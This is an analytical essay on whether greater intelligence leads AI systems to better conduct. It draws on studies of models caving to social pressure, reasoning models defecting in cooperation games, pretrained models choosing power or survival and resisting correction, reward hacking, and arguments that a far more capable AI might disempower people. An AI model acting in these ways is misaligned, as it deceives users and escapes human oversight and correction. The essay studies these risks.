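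Pinker put the idea cautiously. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* quotes him as saying that it "is not crazy", though the article itself treats the effect as real. Some evidence from studying individuals supports the idea. Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2008 that British children who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten held less racist and less traditional views at thirty. But those children also tended to stay in education longer, and the study measured opinions, not conduct.

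The timing fits less well. In Norway, conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell, and the decline appeared even between brothers. Yet Norwegians kept becoming more accepting of gay people. Abstract reasoning may have helped people appreciate some moral arguments, but their attitudes don't depend on test scores continuing to rise.

### Moral answers under pressure

Language models handle hypotheticals easily, so one can ask whether the more capable ones also hold sounder moral beliefs. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied this by putting nine models under social pressure. Each model answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. It then saw the same questions again with a note saying, for example, that leading experts or a large majority had chosen option B. The notes gave no reasons. A model with well-founded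 beliefs should keep its correct answers when the note points to the wrong option, and it should change its mistaken answers when the note points to the right one.

On factual questions, the more capable models were harder to mislead. Under strong pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 6.4% of its correct answers, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, abandoned 67.9%. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between capability and giving in was −0.78. On moral questions it was near zero, at +0.03. The models abandoned 37.1% of the moral answers that matched the benchmark and corrected 36.8% of those that did not, so the direction in which the note pushed them seemed to make no difference. Kim and Flanigan conclude that increased capability alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

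There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. Their capability score is just accuracy on the same factual questions, and their models are older and mostly small. Their correlations also differ slightly from those calculated from their published results for each model, which are −0.88 for factual questions and −0.13 for moral ones. The moral correlation depends heavily on Llama 3.2 1B, which gave in on most factual questions but, oddly, on few moral ones. Without that model, the moral correlation is −0.45, though eight models are too few to establish that either.

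A more serious problem is that before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's moral answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the answers scored as right and those scored as wrong are both random samples of the model's answers, so the same pressure will overturn an equal share of each. The models would then seem to respond the same way to pressure toward right answers and pressure toward wrong ones, even if their own moral beliefs were sound. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% is strange, since Ren, Basart and colleagues had found that models' ability to recognize everyday moral norms rises closely with capability. The benchmark's format or labels may have caused the low scores.

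This objection doesn't apply to one of Kim and Flanigan's results, which depends only on how often the models changed their answers. Models gave in more often when they were told to reason briefly before answering. On moral questions, the share of matching answers they abandoned rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the share of other answers they changed rose by about as much. GPT-4o yielded to supposed experts in 56% of cases when it could reason at length, and in about 10% when it answered directly. In a sample of moral cases where models reasoned and then gave in, about four-fifths included the pressure in their argument. One model reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is common in professional settings, so it is morally acceptable.

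A model can use reasoning to build a case for whatever conclusion the prompt suggests, so more reasoning does not reliably lead to truer beliefs. People do this too, and clever people can do it very well. But reasoning doesn't always make a model's moral answers worse. The reasoning models Takemoto tested came closer to average human choices in car-crash dilemmas.

### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

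*Moral realists* think that there are moral facts, which are true whatever anyone believes about them. The LessWrong essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues from this view that a superintelligence would probably discover the moral facts and act on them. It concedes in a footnote that the argument fails if moral beliefs have no general connection with motivation.

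In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% did so for *internalism*, the view that judging an act to be wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. The argument requires both views. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. A survey can't settle the question, but the argument has less support among these specialists than the popularity of realism suggests.

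Dung's main reply would hold even if internalism were true. He asks us to imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice, but feels no pull to do what is right. Most internalists don't deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor isn't *really* judging that an act is wrong, only using the words. Similarly, if a superintelligence said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it didn't sincerely mean what it said, but it would still have killed everyone. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, so we can't use it to predict what an intelligent machine will do.

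The philosopher Peter Railton suggests another reason for hope, which is that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may be so closely connected that no system could fully master one without the other. Dung answers that this argument concerns ability. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may be able to reconsider that goal, but it has no motive to change it, since that would normally mean fewer paperclips.

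A realist can reply that people do change their goals on reflection. Natural selection favoured humans who left more offspring, yet many people choose to have none, and some give a kidney to a stranger. If humans could reason their way to goals that natural selection didn't favour, it would be odd if a much better reasoner could discover mathematical truths, which are also impossible to see or touch, but never notice that paperclips aren't worth making. Dung's machine escapes this argument only because the example gives it one simple, fixed goal from the start. Language models don't seem to be like that. They learn a mix of half-formed aims from human writing, many of them expressed in moral terms, and an agent whose aims conflict has to think about which should give way.

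This is the realist's best answer, and it describes language models better than the paperclip story does. But it faces the same objection as Aaronson's argument about education, because this kind of reflection works on concerns the agent already has. The Grimké sisters had been horrified at seeing people whipped long before they wrote against slavery. If reflection improves a model's conduct only when training has already given it something like sympathy, the appeal to reason leaves us just as dependent on training.

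Dung also doubts that AI systems resemble humans in this respect, because developers often set a system's goals by a process separate from its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward, and the system becomes good at obtaining it. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect points without finishing the race, and it got better at circling as it became more skilful. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a developer could train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward, and that this argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways, such as by predicting text.

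### Ethics professors and psychopaths

Dung's professor is imaginary, but the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have studied real ones. If moral reasoning improves conduct, people who reason about morality for a living should behave better than their colleagues. In a study published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked several hundred American professors for their opinions on a range of moral questions and about their own behaviour. Their answers about eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork, were the most striking:

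| | Think regularly eating it is morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists and professors outside philosophy differed by 41 percentage points in their opinions about eating meat, but by only 8 points in what they had eaten. The researchers also checked some other conduct directly, including voting records and whether professors answered emails that seemed to come from students, and ethicists did no better than anyone else. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got similar results, except that the ethicists there ate less meat than the other professors.

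These comparisons could be skewed by who chooses to study ethics. If people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to the subject, studying it might have improved them without making them better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment at a university in California. They assigned some classes to study the ethics of eating meat and others to study the ethics of giving to charity, then looked at receipts from the campus cafés. The share of purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group.

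So moral argument can change what people do, at least for a while, though by much less than it changes what they say.

Most of the students presumably disliked animal suffering before the class began. Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, is the obvious place to look for people who lack such feelings. McCluskey uses it to argue against Sumner, whose position, as McCluskey understands it, implies that psychopaths are *incapable* of empathy because their thinking lacks something. If that were true, a mind that lacked nothing would empathize. But in 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than the other men's. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt,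 most of the difference disappeared. The offenders could apparently empathize when they tried, but did not do so spontaneously.

Studies of psychopaths' moral knowledge have had conflicting results. In 1995, James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, which supports Railton's view that moral insensitivity involves a failure of understanding. But in 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Low intelligence doesn't explain the disorder, since psychopathic traits barely correlate with intelligence test scores.

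Psychopaths are too rare to refute a claim about a general tendency, but they make it harder to believe that caring about others comes automatically with understanding them.

### Cooperation when the game repeats

Intelligence can also improve conduct without requiring moral beliefs or kindness. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. In a single game, a selfish player should defect, because defecting scores more whether the other player cooperates (50 rather than 48) or defects (25 rather than 12).

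The calculation changes when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose that each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and that the other player will cooperate until betrayed and then never again. A player who always cooperates can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points, while one who defects from the start can expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125. Defecting gains 2 points in the first round but loses an average of 69 afterwards, so even completely selfish players should cooperate if they can work this out.

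More intelligent people seem to cooperate more when they play the same game repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had people play repeated games in groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Higher intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run, and the effect was strong where a short-term gain came at a long-term cost. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, also increased cooperation, but only temporarily. Lasting cooperation in these games seems to have depended more on foresight than on agreeableness.

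That helps explain why intelligent people might behave better in a society where they meet the same people repeatedly, but it is less reassuring about an AI much more capable than the people it deals with. In a related experiment, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. In another game, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their own preferred outcome. However intelligent the players are, foresight favours cooperation only while the other side can retaliate.

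### One round of a public-goods game

Several researchers have given AI models similar games and tested whether reasoning makes them more cooperative. A common one is the *public goods game*. In one version, each of four players has 100 points and decides whether to keep them or put them into a common pot. The organizer doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including any who put nothing in.

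| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so keeping them always leaves that player 50 points better off. Yet each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does. A player who hasn't worked this out may contribute because sharing seems decent. One who calculates better sees that contributing loses 50 points and may stop.

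Whether it stops depends on what it cares about. The same 50-point sacrifice gives each of the three other players 50 points. If the player values a point for somebody else at $w$ times a point of its own, it should contribute when

$$150w > 50$$

or when $w$ is more than one-third. A player with $w = 0$ will contribute less once it understands the game. A player with $w = 0.5$ will contribute, and understanding the game gives it a better reason to. Calculation reveals the 50 and the 150, but it does not determine $w$.

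### Reasoning models as players

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used exactly these payoffs. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it played a single round without explicit reasoning, but in only 33% when it had to reason in 15 steps before choosing. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut its contributions by more than half. The model was the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain the drop.

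They then compared ordinary models with the same developers' reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single games.

| Developer (ordinary model, reasoning model) | Public goods: ordinary | Public goods: reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% | 95% | 16% |
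| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% | 100% | 96% |

Cooperation fell in all four model families, though hardly at all in Anthropic's. In another game, a player could give up 6 points to take 30 away from someone who had taken points from a third person. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary one, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished more.

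Groups of reasoning models did badly in the public goods game. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures are probably each group's gains from contributing, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. Someone who used o1 as an agent might be pleased with it even as everyone, including that person, became poorer.

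The models' behavior doesn't necessarily show that reasoning made them selfish, because the instructions gave them no goal. The instructions described a game with points and stated that preferable strategies were uncertain. A model that thinks carefully about such a question may decide that the aim is to score as many points as possible. In one trial, GPT-4o's reasoning plan ended with a step to "ensure self-interest". The older models' cooperation in other games may have been partly habit, since they sometimes failed to cooperate even when it was in everyone's interest, including their own. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested models with a game in which cooperating is best for the player whatever the partner does. GPT-4o and two other models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time,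 while three newer reasoning models always did.

Later studies have only partly confirmed Li and Shirado's result. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which players could choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. OpenAI's early reasoning models often contributed little or nothing. On average, o1-mini gave 5.4 of its 20 tokens, while Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, gave 18.7. But raising o3-mini's reasoning effort increased its contributions from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. Its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, probably because its copies relied more on punishments, each of which cost the punisher one token and the victim three.

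*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest check, with 25 models tested on 38 games. Turning on reasoning barely changed how often models cooperated. The rate fell from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one (36.6% against 31.0%). Most of these games lasted ten rounds, so reasoning could also help models see the benefits of cooperating, as it does for people. That may explain why Affonso did not find the steep fall in cooperation that Li and Shirado found in single-round games.

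The set-up of a game can matter more than the model, so one game isn't enough to judge a model's general character. Llama 3.3 70B was generous with its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, but it cooperated in only 20% of Affonso's cooperation games. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), without explicit reasoning, it cooperated 100% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, however much of the game's history it could see.

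Still, Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. The models differed only moderately in how many steps ahead they could reason, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact range is a little misleading, because most models treat a partner as the partner has treated them, and they didn't all face the same opponents. The most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, while the others also played one another. Even so, a gap that wide is hard to attribute to differences in reasoning ability.

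De Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The last round is the most revealing because the other player can no longer respond. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated then, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation. All three had shown that they understood the incentives by cooperating every time in a different game, where cooperation was best for everyone. They differed in whether they defected when it earned them more points and their partner couldn't retaliate.

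GPT-5.2 may not have classed taking a few points from a partner in a game as wrong, so its choice doesn't prove that it acted against a moral belief. But together with the findings on professors' dinners and psychopaths' brain scans, the result suggests that the link between moral belief and motivation is the weakest. Two agents can agree that contributing takes 50 points from the contributor and gives the others 150, and still weigh the others' gain differently. In an AI model, training sets that weight, whether or not the developer meant it to.

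## Bargaining power: good conduct that depends on others' strength

Someone who doesn't care about other people's welfare may still treat them well if they can retaliate, or if working with them brings greater benefits than harming them. On this view, development made societies more humane by making it riskier to mistreat ordinary people. Workers who live close together in cities can riot, and workers with scarce skills can strike or leave. The people in charge then behave better, though their values may not have changed.

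### Votes to prevent a revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built a mathematical model of this idea. They wanted to explain why European elites gave poor men the vote in the nineteenth century, knowing that poor voters would tax them. In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority, who make up a share $\lambda$ of the population. Each poor person has capital $h^p$, and the average for the whole society is $H$. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves only a share $\mu$ for the poor to divide among themselves. If the elite offers nothing, the poor gain from a revolution when

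$$\frac{\mu H}{\lambda} > h^p$$

The left side is what each poor person would have afterwards, and the right side is what each has now.

Suppose that 80% of people are poor and have 1 unit of capital each, while the other 20% have 11 units each, so the average is 3. Each unit of capital earns one unit of income a year. If 40% of the economy would survive a revolution and the poor divided it among themselves, each would get 0.4 × 3 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 units. That is more than the 1 unit they have now, so they would gain by revolting. The elite can prevent this by extending the vote. Poor voters would then choose the highest tax rate that people can't easily avoid, say 30%, and divide the revenue equally among everyone.

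| Outcome | Yearly income of a poor person | Yearly income of an elite member |
|---|---|---|
| No vote and no revolution | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Votes for everyone | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| Revolution, 40% of the economy survives | 1.5 | 0 |
| Revolution, 20% of the economy survives | 0.75 | 0 |

Members of the elite prefer 11 to 8.6, but they also prefer 8.6 to nothing, so they give up power. Now suppose the regime acquires better weapons, so that a revolution would leave only 20% of the economy intact. The poor would be worse off after winning than they are now, so they don't revolt, and the elite concedes nothing. In this example, the elite makes no concessions once a revolution would leave less than about 27% of the economy intact.

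The elite might offer handouts instead of the vote, but it has no reason to continue them once the danger has passed. Suppose the poor can organize a revolution in only one year out of five, and that they value next year's income at 90% of this year's. Handouts that stop in the quiet years are worth about as much to them as a steady income of 1.17, which is less than the 1.5 they would get from a revolution. The vote is worth more to them than these handouts because it lasts. If they could organize in nine years out of ten, handouts would be regular enough to be worth about 1.55, and the elite could keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, got a welfare state before full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the paper, but the examples here hold under the model's assumptions.

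The timing of reform fits the theory fairly well. Riots spread across the English countryside in 1830, and the next year the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Crowds rioted in Hyde Park in 1866, a year before the reform that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden and Germany became full democracies in the turmoil at the end of the First World War. Enlightenment ideas had circulated in both countries since the early nineteenth century, so if those ideas had persuaded elites to reform, it is hard to see why reform took so much longer there.

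Acemoglu and Robinson accept one large exception, women's suffrage, which they attribute mainly to changed values. British suffragettes destroyed letter boxes and bombed railway stations, but they never seriously threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson add that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor. Values may have been decisive because the rich stood to lose little money.

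The basic model leaves out repression. Its elite can only make concessions or lose everything, but real governments can also jail organizers and shoot protesters, so the threat of revolt may make rulers harsher. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. In France, the revolution of 1848 led to votes for all men, but in 1850, after unrest had eased, new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million of them.

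### Trade with strangers

Trade gives people a gentler kind of leverage, because a merchant who cheats loses customers. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested whether people who trade more are also fairer by running economic games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to residents of rural Missouri (*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, 2010). In the simplest one, the *dictator game*, a player decides how to divide a day's wages with an anonymous stranger, who has no say.

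The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of its calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. Communities' average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the money, and their correlation with market involvement was 0.72. After adjustment for age, income, religion and other differences, a share of calories bought that was 20 percentage points higher went with gifts 3.4 points larger.

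A purely self-interested player would give the stranger nothing, because the stranger can't retaliate. Henrich and colleagues suggest that societies which depend on trade with strangers develop norms of fair dealing, and that people come to follow these norms for their own sake. If so, bargaining power can have a lasting effect on character, because people who learned to be fair when unfairness was bad for business stay fair even when they could cheat without consequences.

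The evidence for this sequence is only a correlation among 15 populations. The study did not use fixed effects, because it was examining differences between communities, so it can't rule out that fair-minded communities attracted more trade to begin with. The Au of New Guinea were unusually generous even though they bought only 1% of their calories. Some players may also have been trying to impress the experimenters.

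### Governments that can do without their citizens

Oil allows a more direct test, since it can make a government rich without making it depend on its people. Factories need willing workers, and a government funded by taxes needs people to pay them. An oil field needs few workers, and its owner can sell the oil abroad. If wealth itself makes governments better, oil wealth should help as much as any other kind.

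Oil wealth does not seem to make countries more democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for income and several other factors, he estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many more people, did not have this effect. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the bargaining theory predicts, but accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Ross suggests that oil also pays for patronage and internal security.

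The result is harder to interpret because so many oil states are in the Middle East. When Ross allowed for regional differences, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40%. When he used fixed effects, it was no longer statistically significant.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used fixed effects with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil held back democracy. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that this finding held only before about 1980. No country produced much oil before 1918, and a few foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and oil still had a negative effect on democracy in models with country and year effects. This timing supports the bargaining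 explanation, because oil made no difference until rulers could fund themselves with the revenue.

The process also seems to reverse when oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Government revenue fell, protests became more common, and after 15 years the countries' democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among oil producers. The improvement is less impressive when compared with countries that had no oil. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling behind them before the peak, and afterwards the gap roughly stopped growing.

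Researchers still disagree about how general the pattern is. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy, even after 1980. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link that varied considerably between regions. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian rulers stay in power, according to Schmoll and Swenson in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, a study of 12 countries, found that oil did long-run damage in most cases but not where democracy was already strong. Oil money seems to help rulers refuse new rights more than it helps them abolish secure ones.

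### Powerful agents and everyone else

In nineteenth-century Europe, industrialization strengthened the weaker side by bringing workers together in cities. If AI systems ever have interests that conflict with ours, greater AI capability will instead strengthen those systems relative to us. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, industrialization probably raised $\mu$, and a highly capable AI would lower it. Growing capability improved the treatment of the European poor, but it could therefore worsen the treatment of humans by AI. This doesn't apply today, because developers can retrain a model or shut it down whenever they like.

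McCluskey distinguishes between powerful agents cooperating with one another and their cooperating with humans. Britain after the reform of 1832 shows that the powerful can cooperate among themselves without treating the less powerful the same way. About 813,000 men had the vote, and they settled their disagreements through elections and law. The other 23 million people had no vote, and most members of Parliament saw no need to give them one.

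Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, doubts that a civilization could survive long enough to become very powerful without also growing more benevolent. But survival mainly requires the powerful not to destroy one another, which they can do while treating everyone else badly.

McCluskey thinks the *moral circle*, the group of beings whose welfare people take into account, has grown mostly because people weighed the practical costs and benefits, and only a little because they became more principled. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is hard to explain that way. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Rebellions by enslaved people in the Caribbean can't explain why the British navy spent decades chasing other countries' slave ships.

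In Kaufmann and Pape's explanation, the abolitionists had the bargaining power rather than the enslaved. Religious Dissenters who hated slavery were a minority, but governments often needed their support in Parliament, so the enslaved gained from having them as allies.

### Animals

Farm animals have no leverage. Since 1961 people have become much richer and have learned a great deal about animals' capacity to suffer, yet the number of chickens they kill for food has risen from about 7 billion a year to more than 70 billion, while the human population has less than tripled. Most of those chickens now live in crowded industrial sheds. Few people wish chickens harm, but crowding makes the meat cheaper, and the birds have no way to make people treat them better.

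Horses once had some protection because their owners needed them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. According to Cannon's account of a 2010 talk, Joshua Fox, who writes about the risks of AI, used people's treatment of horses to show how limited this protection is.

Cannon replied that Fox had overlooked the growing influence of the animal rights movement. There is some evidence for his view. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, ten years before it gave the vote to much of the middle class. The European Union banned the barest battery cages for hens from 2012, and in 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, although opponents warned that eggs would cost more. Since hens can't bargain, much of the credit must go to human concern for them. That concern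 has so far won them more space but has not stopped the number of farmed birds from growing.

Our position also differs from a hen's because language models learned from human writing, in which human welfare matters a great deal. They may therefore start with more concern for us than we have for chickens.

### When the power gap grows

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might find kindness useful, develop a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these is likely enough unless developers deliberately design for it.

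Their case against relying on usefulness is simple. People treat each other well partly because others can watch them, reward them and punish them. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox helped to write, argues that this gives an AI a reason to be kind only while humans are about as powerful as it is. A rough formula helps to show what would have to change. An agent has reason to treat people well if

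$$b + r + a > c$$

where $b$ is what it gains from their cooperation, $r$ is the harm they could do if it mistreated them, $a$ is how much it cares about them, and $c$ is what good treatment costs. Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all, so $a = 0$. If $b = 5$, $r = 10$ and $c = 3$, it treats them well. If it becomes so capable that $b$ and $r$ both fall to 1, it stops, though its values are the same as before.

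Good conduct toward people who have power is therefore weak evidence of how they would be treated without it. A better test removes the other side's power, as the last round of de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma did.

People who start to cooperate for advantage sometimes come to value cooperation in itself, as seems to have happened in Henrich and colleagues' trading communities. According to the wiki entry, this is unlikely in a powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goals is less likely to achieve the ones it has now. But that objection assumes that the AI has settled goals and controls its own training. Today's developers change their models' dispositions all the time, and rewarding a model for cooperating might give it a real preference for cooperation or a habit of cooperating only with those who can retaliate. Developers couldn't tell the two apart by the model's training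 scores, because developers always have the power to retaliate during training.

### What might keep people included

One hope is that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. They would need rules about property and promises, and the same rules might also protect people. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that a powerful AI would try to stop rivals from being built. Stopping them would be difficult if several companies already had comparable systems.

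A more serious problem is that rivals can agree to leave everyone else out. From 1859 to 1865, Britain's Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, colluded to keep voting reform out of Parliament. The Conservatives passed a reform in 1867, and some historians think they were competing for new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this explanation, because the reform enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. Competition among AIs would help people more if some AIs cared about them and the others needed those AIs' cooperation, as British governments needed the Dissenters.

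People may also keep some leverage because AI systems rely on human institutions. Models run on chips and electricity that people produce, and the companies that operate them depend on courts to enforce their contracts. An AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep all this working and to protect its reputation for honesty. This leverage lasts only as long as people are hard to replace, and many AI companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly any job.

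Rights that people secure beforehand might survive the change, as democracy did in Norway after it found oil. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as police, soldiers and judges, and they could refuse to help it abolish elections, while machines doing those jobs might not.

The last hope is that an AI would have to give up almost nothing to be kind to us. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so if an AI could use the rest and left our share alone, $c$ in the formula would be so small that even a slight concern for people would be enough. Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2024 essay by pointing out that Bernard Arnault doesn't give 77 dollars to anyone who asks, although that is about the same fraction of his fortune. He is right that a small $c$ gives an AI no reason to be kind if $a$ is zero. But many rich people do give money to strangers, and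 a model trained on human writing may well have some concern for humans.

People left entirely free could build another AI to compete with the first, though, and that might be a bigger disadvantage for the first AI than losing sunlight. An AI that cared about people only slightly might keep them fed and comfortable but take away their freedom.

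## Direct tests: larger models and successive models

AI developers often train several sizes of a model on similar text by similar methods. Comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment, which nobody can run on countries. Testing the models right after pretraining also excludes most of the effects of deliberate alignment work.

### Size before alignment training

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested the pretrained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It used three sets of questions with two possible answers. The first set tests for popular misconceptions. In the second, a fictional user states his views before asking a question, and the model can agree with him or not. The third asks whether the model would choose power, wealth or its own survival, and whether it would accept correction.

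As model size increased, false answers fell from 53% to 12%, but the rate of agreement with the user rose from 61% to 96%. Risky answers to the third set stayed between 37% and 48%, with no clear trend. The larger models were more accurate and better at detecting what a user wanted to hear, but no less likely to choose power.

If intelligence improved values by itself, the last figure should have fallen. That it did not is only modest evidence, because a pretrained model's answer may just reflect the kind of document the question resembles, and because the Qwen2.5 models differ somewhat in design as well as size.

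### Does correction get cheaper?

A weaker hope is that good values become easier to instil as models improve, even if they don't appear unaided. Canale's main aim was to find a way of measuring this. He defines the *alignment burden* as the effort that a particular training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For each kind of misbehaviour $r$, he supposes that the burden depends on model size $N$ as

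$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

where $a_r$ sets the overall level and $\alpha_r$ sets how fast the burden grows. He then assumes that the developer's budget grows in proportion to $N$, so correction takes up a share of the budget proportional to

$$\frac{B_r(N)}{N} = a_r N^{\alpha_r - 1}$$

If $\alpha_r$ is below 1, this share shrinks as models grow. If it equals 1, the share stays the same. If it is above 1, the share rises until the developer no longer has the resources for the correction.

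The dividing line is 1 only because the safety budget is assumed to grow in proportion to model size, $N$. If the budget grows as $N^\beta$, the line is $\beta$. For example, a developer that doubles the training text whenever it doubles the model's size uses four times as much computing power. If its safety budget grows at the same rate as its computing power, the line is 2. If it never increases its safety budget, the line is 0.

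To estimate the exponents, Canale gave every size of Qwen2.5 the same corrective training and recorded how much computing power it took to reach a target. The targets were at most 10% false answers, 5% risky answers and 55% agreement with the user, without much loss of general knowledge. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest. For risky answers he estimated an exponent of 0.48, so the computing power needed rises by a factor of

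$$144^{0.48} \approx 11$$

while the budget rises by a factor of 144. If the correction took 1% of the smallest model's budget, it would take about 0.08% of the largest one's. The table gives the same calculation for the other exponents and for an invented case above the line.

| Problem to correct | Exponent (range) | Computing power needed, largest against smallest | Share of budget at 72B, if 1% at 0.5B |
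|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.8 times | 0.005% |
| Risky answers about power, wealth and survival | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 11 times | 0.08% |
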